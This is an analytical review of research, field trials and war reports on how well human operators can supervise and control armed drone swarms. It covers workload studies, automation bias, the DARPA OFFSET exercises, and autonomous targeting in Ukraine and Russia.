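Most experiments keep the number of robots fixed, but a swarm in combat would shrink as the enemy shot drones down and grow as reinforcements arrived. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching, using two online studies with 34 people in all. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flocking across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants then named its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. The task measured how well people could keep track of many moving objects, and was not meant to imitate a real crash, which software could often report automatically.

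In the first study, 16 people watched groups of 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by two or stayed the same from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people watched 8 to 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16 between clips. This let the researchers compare ratings for the same number of drones when the preceding clip differed.

Reported workload stayed elevated after small reductions in the number of drones. Ten drones, for example, tended to feel at least as demanding after a clip of twelve as after another clip of ten. After small increases, people generally reported the same workload or less than if the number had not changed. Accuracy showed no clear pattern after small changes in either direction. When the number changed by eight or more, the differences in workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after reductions.

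Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger jumps would move the workload ratings further from normal, but they moved the ratings less than smaller jumps did. The researchers attribute this to large changes shocking people into a mental reset. Some participants did describe large increases as stressful or disorienting. But people may also have kept their ratings close to the previous one after a small change, which would produce the same pattern without any lingering strain. The researchers call the first study's results "modest but promising" and report no tests of statistical significance.

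The researchers recommend adding robots gradually where possible. The loss of accuracy is a better reason to do so than the participants' ratings, which depend on how people use the scale. If a dozen drones join a swarm at once, the operator may miss things just after they arrive. But the experiment covered only the seven seconds after robots were added, so it cannot show how long the problem would last.

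Participants in these experiments watched simulated drones for short periods, in safety and with no enemy jamming their radios. None had to decide whether to use force. Fear and exhaustion could make soldiers perform worse than these volunteers, while training could make them perform better. DARPA has measured workload in field trials with real robots, but those were also exercises. The laboratory figures are therefore a poor guide to how many armed drones a soldier could control. The finding that people know less about each machine as the number grows is more likely to apply to soldiers, because human attention is limited.

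### Deference to machine advice

An operator who cannot examine each drone has to rely on what the software reports and recommends. Psychologists call excessive reliance of this kind "automation bias". *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested it in two simulations of drone strikes.

Participants saw eight images in succession, each for 650 milliseconds and each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot then gave advice, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The advice was random, but the participants did not know this.

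In the first experiment, the 135 participants changed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, the 423 online participants did so in 67.3% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The researchers had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it could be wrong. A humanlike appearance made little difference, since participants still changed their minds 65.1% of the time when a plain machine gave its answer in a text box.

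Deferring may have been reasonable. Participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right. If the robot had been more accurate than they were, following it would have saved lives in the simulation. The experiment does show that people will defer on a life-and-death question with little evidence that the robot is competent. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military targeting, and they did not recruit soldiers.

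Future officers did better in a different test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people from the general public in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

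In the rounds where people could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials where the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model gives about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, although some people may have done so because they were confident in their own answer.

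Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while this description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better judgement. But the groups differed in other ways. Cadets were more accurate in the practice rounds and took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar.

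The two studies' results probably differ in part because Kahn's participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory. This explanation is untested, and the samples and tasks also differed. If it is right, an operator's resistance to bad advice depends heavily on having time and evidence to check it. An operator with half a second per drone would be closer to the position of Holbrook's participants, even with a cadet's training.

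People can also be wary of machine advice on moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military dilemmas, found that participants who received advice from a robot often doubted that it understood ethics. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and none mentioned following the advice blindly. But people do not always notice what influences them, and Holbrook and colleagues measured participants' behaviour rather than relying on their accounts of it. An operator could distrust a machine's morals and still believe its report that a vehicle is a tank, and that report may determine whether the operator approves the attack.

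### Approving many targets

Holbrook and Kahn each gave people one decision at a time, so neither study tested how a queue of decisions affects deference. An operator approving targets for a whole swarm would face such a queue. The closest experiment on workload, *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025), had one person supervise several simulated drones looking for victims in a search-and-rescue task. The operator had to approve each suspected victim because the image-recognition software sometimes misidentified rocks and branches as people.

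When the software was highly confident, the drone stopped and waited for the operator. When it was less confident, the drone looked more closely and sent an alert that would expire. Barr and colleagues also built a software adviser that suggested the operator's next action. In a preliminary test, the adviser's messages appeared in a separate tab. Operators felt under pressure to answer the drones' many alerts and often missed the advice, so the researchers put the alerts and advice in one list. In the main experiment, the adviser significantly improved the team's performance, but this does not show whether operators were good at rejecting its bad suggestions.

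One order can direct many drones, but a person must check each suspected target separately. If a proper check takes 30 seconds and each drone proposes a target every ten minutes, one person can keep up with 20 drones. With 200 drones, a new proposal arrives every three seconds. Requiring a human in the loop therefore limits the size of an armed swarm, unless the army adds operators, makes drones wait or rushes the checks.

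*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* argues that fighter pilots who supervise armed drones may check targets too hastily. If a drone's software quickly offers a list of targets, the pilot may not notice that one of them is a civilian aircraft.

Engineers could shorten the queue by having the software propose only targets with high confidence scores. This would remove many false alarms, but those that remained would all have high scores, and an operator who can see the scores might find these false alarms the hardest to reject.

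## Field trials: one commander and a hundred robots

The main evidence on swarm commanders outside the laboratory comes from DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. Two teams, one led by Raytheon BBN and the other by Northrop Grumman, built swarms of small aircraft and ground vehicles from cheap commercial robots and tested them at American training sites for urban warfare. The final exercise took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021. None of the robots carried a real weapon. A robot "attacked" by coming within Bluetooth range of a beacon that represented an enemy fighter or a bomb, and the beacon could disable the robot in the same way.

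In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the two people who commanded the Raytheon team's swarm at Fort Campbell. They answer their title's question "Yes!". Their data support that answer if supervising means keeping a large group of robots busy on a search, but are much weaker evidence that one person could control the force such a group might use.

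### How the commander worked

The commander worked in an upstairs room with no view of the robots, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town with an icon for each robot. Pointing a hand controller at an icon brought up the robot's battery level, equipment and current task, and whether its reported position was up to date.

Many of the robots' orders came from a mission plan that the team had written beforehand and could test in simulation. The commander started each stage of the plan by pressing a virtual button. The commander could also respond to what the robots found by issuing "tactics", ready-made orders such as searching a building or returning to base. Searching the outside of one building took five drones, four for the walls and one for the roof. The commander could pick the drones or leave the choice to the dispatcher, a program that assigned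 the nearest free drones with the right cameras. Each drone then planned its own route, using other drones' positions sent by the dispatcher.

This is close to what Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call a central controller, because one program hands out the tasks. But the drones steered around one another by themselves, and one with a low battery could hand its task to a fresh drone through the dispatcher. The Northrop team's robots instead bid for tasks in an auction. Both groups fit the definition of a swarm, although Taranta and colleagues, who built the Northrop system, think "multi-robot system" is a more accurate term for it.

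### How Adams and colleagues measured workload

Both commanders had helped develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017 and used the headset interface for three to eight hours a week. During their shifts they wore a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, while a meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software used these readings to estimate the commander's cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload. The researchers added a figure for visual workload, put the total on a scale of 100 and counted 60 or more as overload. The software and the threshold came from earlier laboratory work in which a person supervised a single simulated aircraft.

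The team collected data during twelve shifts. Because of rain, it ran four of them in a hotel conference room with only simulated robots. The other eight took place at the training site, mostly with a mixture of physical and simulated robots. On the main days, 14 to 17 November, the team had 81 to 93 physical vehicles, but the number ranged from 27 to 140 across those eight shifts.

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3.1%) were in the overload range. Adams and colleagues report 3.19%, which is 377 divided by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of by the total. Without the hotel shifts, the share is 2.9%. It varied widely between shifts. The table shows the eight outdoor shifts and the hotel shift with the most overload. Its vehicle numbers come mainly from the briefings before each shift, so fewer vehicles may have moved.

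| Shift (November 2021) | Commander | Physical vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 (hotel) | 1 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 12th | 2 | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13th | 1 | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14th | 1 | 93 | 80–118 | 0.5% |
| 16th (visitors' day) | 2 | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | 2 | 81 (118 planned) | 30–125 | 6.1% |
| 17th, 14:00 | 1 | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18th, 10:00 | 2 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
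| 18th, 13:30 | both (only 1 measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

Overload did not rise steadily with the number of robots. The highest rate came from a shift with 26 simulated robots in a hotel, while the shift with 93 physical vehicles had almost none. The commander may matter more than the number of robots. Outdoors, commander 2 was overloaded in 5.2% of the estimates and commander 1 in 0.7%. But there were only two commanders, and they never commanded the same shift under the same conditions, so the difference between them may be partly or wholly due to the day's work.

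### Gaps in the workload data

The largest gap concerns vision, which the commander's job mainly depends on. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers substituted an average value from a model of the earlier laboratory task. The figure for vision therefore stayed the same whether the commander was watching three icons or ninety. Commander 1 later ranked vision as the largest part of the work, at 35% of the total.

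The noise meter kept stopping because of a factory setting, and in the five shifts where it worked for a while, only 21.9% of its readings were good. The researchers replaced the bad readings with random values drawn around the average of the good ones. Several shifts had no usable speech data, so they filled it in from the model. Stress probably pushed some estimates too high, because it raises the heart rate, which the software then counts as physical activity. The errors may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much, so the 3.1% is a rough figure.

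The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes, and their ratings were generally lower than the sensor estimates. But on 17 November, a distraction prevented the only rating due at a moment of high estimated workload. Such ratings can miss the moments of highest workload because people are least able to answer questions when they are busiest.

A low average workload can also mean that the swarm was not doing much. On 17 November, faults in the radio network kept nearly all the physical vehicles on the ground for the first hour and a half. In the final shift, commander 1's workload was low at times because the team was waiting for something to happen. The 97% of estimates in the normal range include these quiet periods.

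### When the commanders were overloaded

The visitors' day, 16 November, is a better test of a swarm in heavy use. The team wanted to keep as many vehicles as possible moving while guests watched, and commander 2 reported the maximum level of stress shortly before the start. During the first 35 minutes, the commander sent out 74 physical vehicles, many more than once, and 70 of 432 estimates (16.2%) were in overload. After the guests left, the rate fell to 4.7%. The effect of the audience is hard to separate from that of the faster pace, but soldiers in combat would face both pressure and a fast pace.

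Much of the extra work came from robots getting in one another's way. The commander would normally have waited for blocked drones to find their own way out, an example of neglect benevolence. But with guests watching, the commander stepped in early and issued new orders to clear the jam.

The longest overload of the day lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander tried to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many the enemy beacons had disabled and how many needed new batteries. Losing track in this way would be serious with an armed swarm, because a commander who does not know which machines are still working cannot be sure which ones might attack.

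On 17 November, technical failures caused the longest overload of the exercise, which lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The radio network had failed repeatedly, and the team restarted the system with simulated robots while commander 2 tried to get orders through. Later in the same shift, physical drones took off in gusty wind and some began to fall. The headset was not receiving the vehicles' positions, and the commander could not issue orders until the team fixed this. The recall began about six minutes after the launch. These events fit the laboratory finding that strain rises when an automated plan breaks down. They also show that a trained person can be present and trying to intervene but be unable to.

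Commander 1 described another shift in which position reports arrived at least half a minute late. The team kept giving orders even though it knew the display was wrong. "We were flying blind", the commander said. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 300 metres in half a minute, most of the width of the Fort Campbell training town.

Both commanders found it hard to select individual robots. Commander 1 felt "red lined" when the dispatcher's automatic choices were not trustworthy and had to pick out vehicles one by one for every order. In one case, the dispatcher would assign both simulated and real drones, so the commander had to select only the simulated ones from the launch area. A mistake could have endangered the safety crew nearby.

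### One person, a hundred robots

Adams and colleagues' "Yes!" depends on how one counts the robots and the people. In the shifts with workload data, no commander working alone had 100 physical vehicles in action. The visitors' day total of 103 different vehicles included 30 simulated ones. Simulated drones appear on the display like real ones, so they are a reasonable test of the interface, but they cannot block one another or crash into a power line. Two commanders shared the final shift, which had 140 physical vehicles.

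The Northrop team passed the mark with physical robots. Taranta and colleagues report that one operator controlled 174 of them, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. They did not measure the operator's workload and wrote that a proper user study should follow once better tactics were ready. In *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces*, Williamson, Taranta and colleagues (2023) write that the same team normally used about 40 aircraft and 20 ground vehicles, and close to 100 robots in stress tests. The two accounts may count different things, such as robots switched on and robots moving, but 174 was clearly a peak.

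Several people shared the work in each team. In the Raytheon team, a colleague told the commander which plans and tactics to issue, others watched for danger in the streets, and a crew changed batteries. Both commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their workload. The Northrop team divided the job more formally. Its swarm commander decided what to do, and a separate swarm operator directed the robots. A health engineer dealt with faulty machines and radio problems, and a field officer led eight or nine support staff. Taranta and colleagues say they arrived at these roles partly by finding out how much one person could handle.

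That makes 12 or 13 people for 174 robots, or about 14 robots each. Many of the support staff were there because the batteries were small and an experiment needs safety observers, and Taranta and colleagues expect the need for them to shrink. The split between commander and operator matters more for human control. It gives the commander time to think about the mission while the operator works the screen, but the commander, who makes the decisions, may see less of what the robots are doing.

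### What kept robots on the ground

Space, batteries and radio links limited the swarms at least as much as human attention did. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) examines traffic jams in the Raytheon team's swarm. The team had hoped to bring 250 vehicles to Fort Campbell but had only 183. Its earlier plans were for 240, but the launch area could safely hold only 192 drones and 14 ground vehicles, because the spacing had to allow for GPS errors of up to five metres.

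Before the exercise, Brown and Adams ran 1,600 simulated missions in which 60 drones set off to search twelve buildings. Placing the drones four metres apart instead of two reduced the total time they spent blocked, but wider spacing usually helped little more. Launching in two waves 90 seconds apart also helped, though too many waves could make the jams worse. The number of jams was misleading, because the worst cases had fewer of them. Drones stuck over the launch area never got far enough to block one another elsewhere.

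The logs from the visitors' day record 241 blockages that lasted a minute or less, 195 of them under 30 seconds, and very few longer ones. When Brown and Adams simulated the same plan afterwards, the blockages occurred at similar times, with a correlation of 0.82. One difference was that the simulated drones crowded together at a heavily defended building, where enemy beacons had disabled the real drones before they could crowd. Simulation can therefore help a team plan a launch, but it predicts poorly where the robots will end up if it leaves out the enemy.

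The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and people had to replace them by hand. Someone revived disabled drones by walking through the launch area with a Bluetooth device, which was safe only after most drones had landed. The Raytheon team's vehicles needed line of sight to a radio mast, so they lost contact behind buildings and indoors.

The Northrop team used a mesh network, in which robots relay messages for one another, and it worked much better than the team's earlier radios. At an exercise in 2020, the team had up to 80 robots switched on but could give tasks to only a few at a time. The robots found about a fifth of the targets and other objects hidden in the town. At Fort Campbell, one run found more than 600 objects in 20 minutes. But a single program still turned the operator's orders into tasks, and if it failed, nobody could command the swarm.

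The ground robots could not judge their position well enough to drive into buildings by themselves, so Taranta and colleagues took part mainly in the first of the mission's four phases, in which the swarm spreads out and gathers information. The later phases included combat, a raid and the capture of key positions. The record of 174 robots under one operator therefore comes mostly from searching, the task for which close control of each machine matters least.

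Giving orders was also less reliable for newcomers. The Northrop operator drew symbols on a map to issue tactics, and a second operator, wearing an augmented-reality headset, could draw them in the air. The software recognised the symbols well when its regular users, who were researchers on the project, drew them. It often misread those of guests, and people who gestured while talking could set off commands by accident. One user reported, "I drew at the wrong location. Now there's a tactic at my feet." Williamson and colleagues think training the software on each new operator would solve the recognition problem. Operators could still draw the right symbol in the wrong place.

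### Completing a mission and judging an attack

The OFFSET trials tested whether a swarm could find its targets and reach them, but did little to test a person's ability to judge an attack. That person has to decide whether the target is lawful, how many civilians the attack might harm and whether that harm would be excessive for the military gain. The person must also be able to call the attack off if the facts change.

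The organisers removed the hardest part of the judgement by marking the town with printed tags, square patterns similar to QR codes. The 1,901 tags at Fort Campbell stood for enemy fighters, civilians, bombs, medics and other things. When a robot's camera read a tag, software looked up its number and put the matching icon on the commander's map. Some tags had a second one nested inside. From a distance, a robot could read only the outer tag, which showed that it had found a person or an object. It had to come closer to read the inner tag, which showed whether the person or object was hostile, friendly or harmless. The inner tag left no doubt, whereas a real person with a rifle may be a soldier, a police officer or a farmer.

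DARPA used tags so that the teams could concentrate on making the swarms bigger, which is sensible for an engineering trial. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that software for recognising real objects would make more mistakes and might increase the commander's workload. The commander could not easily have checked for such mistakes. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, the network had little capacity and the robots often lost contact. There was no video inside buildings. A commander in this position has to trust the software's label, much like the participants in Holbrook's experiments.

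The pace would also be a problem if the orders were attacks. On the visitors' day, commander 2 issued fourteen tactics in about a minute, after preparing orders in the minutes before, and later issued a single tactic meant for nearly sixty vehicles. Someone searching a town can reasonably work like this, because an unnecessary search uses only a little battery power. If the fourteen orders had been attacks, the commander would have had about four seconds to check each one a last time. Commander 1 also said there was no real mechanism for changing the structure of the prepared plan during a mission, so the commander had to respond to new information with separate orders.

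Adams and colleagues recorded how busy the commanders were but not how often they gave a wrong order or overlooked a civilian. The researchers write that the commanders completed their missions but don't report how many targets the swarm found or secured. The commanders' normal workload therefore doesn't show whether they made good decisions about force, or any at all. A test of control over force would need ambiguous targets, civilians who enter the area after the order, and a record of how often the commander notices in time and stops the attack. Researchers could run this test with the same harmless beacons.

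Nobody appears to have published such a test, or any measurements of operators' workload, awareness or decisions from a 2025 or 2026 field trial. The best field data still come from five years ago, when two engineers commanded a system they had helped to build.

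## Reports from war and from current weapons programmes

Since the OFFSET trials, small armed swarms have gone into combat in Ukraine, and several companies have tested weapons that leave more decisions to software. Most public accounts come from the companies that sell the software, the armed forces that use it, or Ukrainian investigators who have taken Russian drones apart. Companies tend to stress autonomy when promoting performance and human control when responding to ethical concerns. Public accounts are therefore often vaguest about which decisions people make and which they leave to the software.

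### Swarmer in Ukraine

On 2 September, The Wall Street Journal (2025) published the first detailed account of swarms in combat, and Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* reproduces much of it. The swarms used software from a company called Swarmer. Ukrainian forces first used it about a year earlier to lay mines, and later to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. An unnamed Ukrainian officer said his unit had used it more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that others had used up to eight. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said the company had tested it with up to 25.

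In a common mission, one drone scouts a Russian trench and two others bomb it. The operator gives the drones a zone to search. The scout maps a route for the bombers, and the drones themselves decide which one drops its bombs and when. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, that choice depends on each bomber's distance from the target, remaining battery and remaining bombs. The bombers keep attacking until the software recognises that they have destroyed the target.

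It is less clear who chooses the target. In the Journal's account, the operator gives the drones a zone and "the command to engage when it is spotted". If this is a standing order, the software picks the trench and the swarm is an autonomous weapon. Or the operator could give the command only after the scout has found something. *Drone Swarms Go to War* supports the second reading, since it describes the operator ordering strikes on targets marked in the scout's video. That would make the swarm semi-autonomous, though it is still unclear whether a person or the software marks the targets. Cherevko (2025) summarised the same Journal report under the headline *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, which doesn't mention the operator.

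The operator can also abort the mission. However, to make the swarm harder to jam, the operator can transmit to it only once a minute. If an order to abort has to wait for the next transmission, a drone flying at 10 metres per second could travel up to 600 metres before receiving it. The delay matters little if the bombers are still on their way, but the order may come too late if they are already over the trench.

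The system reduces staffing less than the phrase "one operator" suggests. A typical mission uses three people for three drones: an operator, a planner and a navigator. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* notes that each drone would otherwise need its own pilot, and pilots need support staff too. The reduction in staff would be much larger if the same crew could manage 25 drones in combat. Swarmer designed the software for up to 690 drones and was preparing a test with 100.

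Swarmer has a lot to gain from a good reputation. It raised $2.7 million in 2024, and in September 2026 it agreed to buy a maker of ground robots for up to $224 million, according to Militarnyi's *Swarmer Acquires Ukrainian UGV Manufacturer Ratel Robotics* (2026). Two of its products have reportedly flown more than 10,000 missions combined, but this figure does not show how often the drones coordinated. The officer's numbers are more believable because they are modest and he does not sell the software, although an officer in a country at war also has reasons to promote that country's technology.

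### Has Ukraine really used swarms?

The Journal described the use of swarms in Ukraine as routine, but Tollast later judged that nobody had used them there on a meaningful scale. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Tollast describes battlefield swarming as "groups of collectively intelligent drones that autonomously react to new situations". Under UNIDIR's looser definition, three drones that divide a bombing run among themselves are a swarm. Swarmer's drones only partly meet Tollast's description, because they adapt when one runs low on battery but cannot dodge fire.

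The remaining disagreement is about scale. A hundred missions with three drones each come to about 300 flights, while Russia has sent hundreds of drones in a single attack. In *Drone Swarms: Where Tactics End and Strategy Begins*, an analysis for the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, Veselov (2026) accepts that Swarmer's system shows "elements of real swarm behavior" but finds that neither side has used swarms at scale. The Journal's report and Tollast's judgement can therefore both be right. Some Ukrainian units use small swarms regularly, but swarms are a tiny part of the drone war. *Drone Swarms Go to War* overstates their use by calling them "a battlefield staple".

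Drones can have large effects without forming a swarm. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine used 117 small drones hidden deep inside Russia to attack bomber bases. Tollast calls the attack "swarm-like" because the drones used autopilot and machine-vision software. Veselov points out that the drones did not act as a group and credits the result to eighteen months of planning.

More recent Ukrainian reports mostly concern systems that are not clearly swarms. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published on 6 November, describes software for drones that carry cargo to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control in the final minutes. This fits single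 operator, multi-platform control, because one program plans the routes and the ministry does not describe the drones coordinating with each other. The ministry says a battalion called the Da Vinci Wolves doubled its deliveries within a month, but it gives neither the starting number nor any other possible causes.

Ukraine is also buying drones that find their own targets. In government tests, systems from six of seven companies passed after detecting and striking moving ground targets autonomously, according to the OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry gives no error rates and does not describe what else was on the range. If the range was otherwise empty, drones that passed may still be unable to tell an army truck from a farmer's.

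### Russian drones without a pilot

The strongest evidence of weapons with no human input after launch comes from Russian wreckage. Ukrainian technicians who examined captured V2U attack drones found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drones. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. People choose where to send the V2U, and the drone then navigates and selects its own target.

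The V2U may also coordinate in groups without radio. CSIS reports that groups of the drones used visual markings, presumably to recognise one another through their cameras. If that is right, a group of V2Us is both a swarm and an autonomous weapon. The missing radio parts are good physical evidence about each drone, but the evidence for coordination is weaker, because drones flying the same programmed route can look coordinated from the ground. CSIS drew on Ukrainian soldiers' accounts and more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and both sides have reasons to exaggerate what Russian weapons can do.

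Ukrainian investigators have linked another type of drone to the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, who were killed by debris when a small winged drone heading for a petrol station hit a wall. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) summarises The New York Times's investigation. The Ukrainian investigators believe that the Russian military programs such drones with an approximate destination, and that software then looks for objects such as propane tanks and steers towards one. They recovered unencrypted images and code from unexploded drones, and the code indicated what kinds of target the software had been trained to recognise.

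Ukraine stands to benefit from this conclusion, but the Times photographed the computer module, and a CSIS researcher called the Nvidia chips inside it the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI. The chips alone are weak evidence because they are cheap and have many uses, but the code is more convincing. It is still uncertain whether the software's choice caused the three deaths, because the drone crashed before reaching the petrol station. Whoever sent it there had already decided to attack a place where civilians were likely to be.

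In its larger attacks, Russia sends hundreds of Shahed-type drones along with decoys to exhaust Ukraine's air defences, but Veselov finds no public evidence that the drones divide targets among themselves or reorganise after losses. Some decoys may relay radio signals, which would connect the drones but would not mean that they make decisions together. Public ideas about Chinese swarms are based partly on light shows, which reveal little about China's weapons. Tollast notes that these shows are entirely pre-programmed. Israel's radar-hunting Harpy, which is not a swarm, has been in service since the 1990s.

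### What companies have demonstrated

On 13 January 2026 the software company Auterion (2026) announced that one operator had destroyed three targets at once with three armed drones at Camp Blanding, a military range in Florida. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force. The software navigated, kept the drones in formation and out of one another's way, and guided the final approach to each target. This division of tasks is close to what military planners mean by a human in the loop.

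Auterion calls the test a "global first" and the environment "contested", but in its announcement it does not mention jamming or say whether the operator could stop a drone during its final approach. Soldiers and sailors watched the test, but the company quotes only its founder. The test is good evidence that the equipment worked once, but it used three targets that the organisers had set up beforehand, so it shows little about how well one person would choose between thirty uncertain ones.

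A Swedish test the same month automated more of the process. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) brought the test to wider attention in September. A drone flying over a snowy range spotted several objects, rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had drawn the map, set the limits of the mission and started it. The test used a single drone, not a swarm.

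*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by Scaleout, the company that made the software, explains how the drone selects a target. It recognises vehicles in its camera images and estimates each one's distance by comparing its apparent size with the known size of that type of vehicle. It then uses a formula to score the possible targets on criteria that people set beforehand, and pursues the one with the highest score. It can switch to a higher-scoring target mid-flight without human approval. If it loses sight of the target, it flies to the last known position and searches again. Scaleout describes no step in which the drone checks for civilians nearby.

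Scaleout writes that the drone flew with no operator in the loop and no network connection. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Amir's article, adds that a pilot was on standby and that the link stayed connected throughout. Both accounts can be true if nobody used the link, but the second describes a much safer test. Scaleout calls the conditions arctic, although the range at Karlskoga is about 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle. BAE Systems Bofors, whose event it was, did not mention the strike in its press release.

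Scaleout wants to extend the system to swarms that divide up search areas and pass targets to one another. It also plans for army units to retrain the recognition software on what they see in the field, and for the updates to reach whole swarms automatically. Retraining could help the drones recognise new camouflage. But an update might also change what the drones attack, so operators' expectations could be wrong and earlier test results might no longer apply.

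Shield AI, an American company, tested its Hivemind software in Oklahoma on a V-BAT, an aircraft that can circle for hours, and several fast Hornet attack drones. The V-BAT relayed messages between the ground station and the Hornets. According to InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), people loaded a general plan before take-off, and during the flight the software changed the aircraft's courses and reassigned targets between them without human intervention. But the V-BAT also relayed updated orders from the ground, so people may have supplied some of the new targets. The account is third-hand and does not mention live weapons.

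Shield AI and Destinus, the maker of the Hornet, have also tested strikes in Segovia, Spain. UAS Vision's *Shield AI and Destinus Demonstrate Autonomous Strike and Teaming Capabilities* lists mission planning at a ground station and in-flight target updates among the steps. It is again unclear who approved the updates.

### The last chance to stop an attack

Makers rarely explain what happens between a person's last decision and the explosion, but the Danish company Nordic Wing gives some detail. Its representative told Nordic Defence Sector, a trade news site, that a person always confirms the target before its Raptor drone locks on. If the drone cannot find the target, runs low on power, suffers a critical failure or loses its radio link for a prolonged period, it destroys itself in the air. The company does not define "prolonged".

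| System | Last decision a person must make | Can a person stop it after that? | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer | Ordering the strike | Yes, but contact may come only once a minute | The company and a Ukrainian officer |
| Ukrainian cargo drones | Steering in the final minutes | A person is still flying the drone | Ukraine's defence ministry |
| Auterion | Authorising the strikes | Not stated | The company |
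| Swedish test drone | Starting the mission | Yes in the test, but not if the link fails | The company and press reports |
| Shield AI | Loading the plan, and perhaps sending new targets | Not stated | The company, through press reports |
| Nordic Wing's Raptor | Confirming the target | Not stated, but it destroys itself after a long loss of contact | The company |
| Russian V2U | Launching it | Apparently not | Ukrainian technicians, through CSIS |
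| Drone in Zaporizhzhia | Setting the destination and launching it | Apparently not | Ukrainian investigators, through the press |

The label "human in the loop" does not specify when a person confirms a target, which may be five seconds before impact or ten minutes before. This interval would be more informative than the label, but none of the makers gives it in these accounts.

### Jamming, speed and too few pilots

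Jamming is the main military reason for leaving more decisions to machines. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses. This can block satellite navigation, so that the drone may get lost, or the control link, so that the pilot can no longer see the drone's video or send it commands. Autonomous navigation solves the loss of satellite navigation without taking any decision about force away from a person, as in Ukraine's cargo drones. Those drones still rely on a communications link, so the ministry overstates their resistance to electronic warfare when it calls them "invulnerable" to it.

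Armies have several ways to deal with a blocked control link, and they affect human control differently. Another drone can relay the signal, as the V-BAT did. A person can choose the target while the link still works and let software fly the last stretch. The drone can also choose the target itself, like the V2U, so that there is no link to jam. A fibre-optic cable lets the pilot see and steer until impact despite radio jamming, but this way of keeping a person in control creates litter.

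Jamming therefore justifies some autonomy, but not necessarily autonomous target selection. The case for autonomous target selection is strongest deep behind enemy lines, where an army may be unable to relay a signal and targets such as missile launchers may move before the drone arrives. Closer to the front, there are more alternatives. Tollast writes that high-definition video links can suddenly fail after a few kilometres, but that newer equipment reaches 10 kilometres or more and that most drone attacks in Ukraine happen well within that distance.

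Speed is the second reason. Auterion's founder, Lorenz Meier, wants to shorten the time from decision to impact until it "happens faster than the enemy can react". If an operator has to steer drones one after another, the defenders have time to recover between hits, whereas a group that arrives together can use up their ammunition. But most of this gain comes from flying and timing the attack, which software can do after a person has approved the targets. Speed is a better reason to let software select targets when they are incoming missiles than when they are fixed positions such as trenches.

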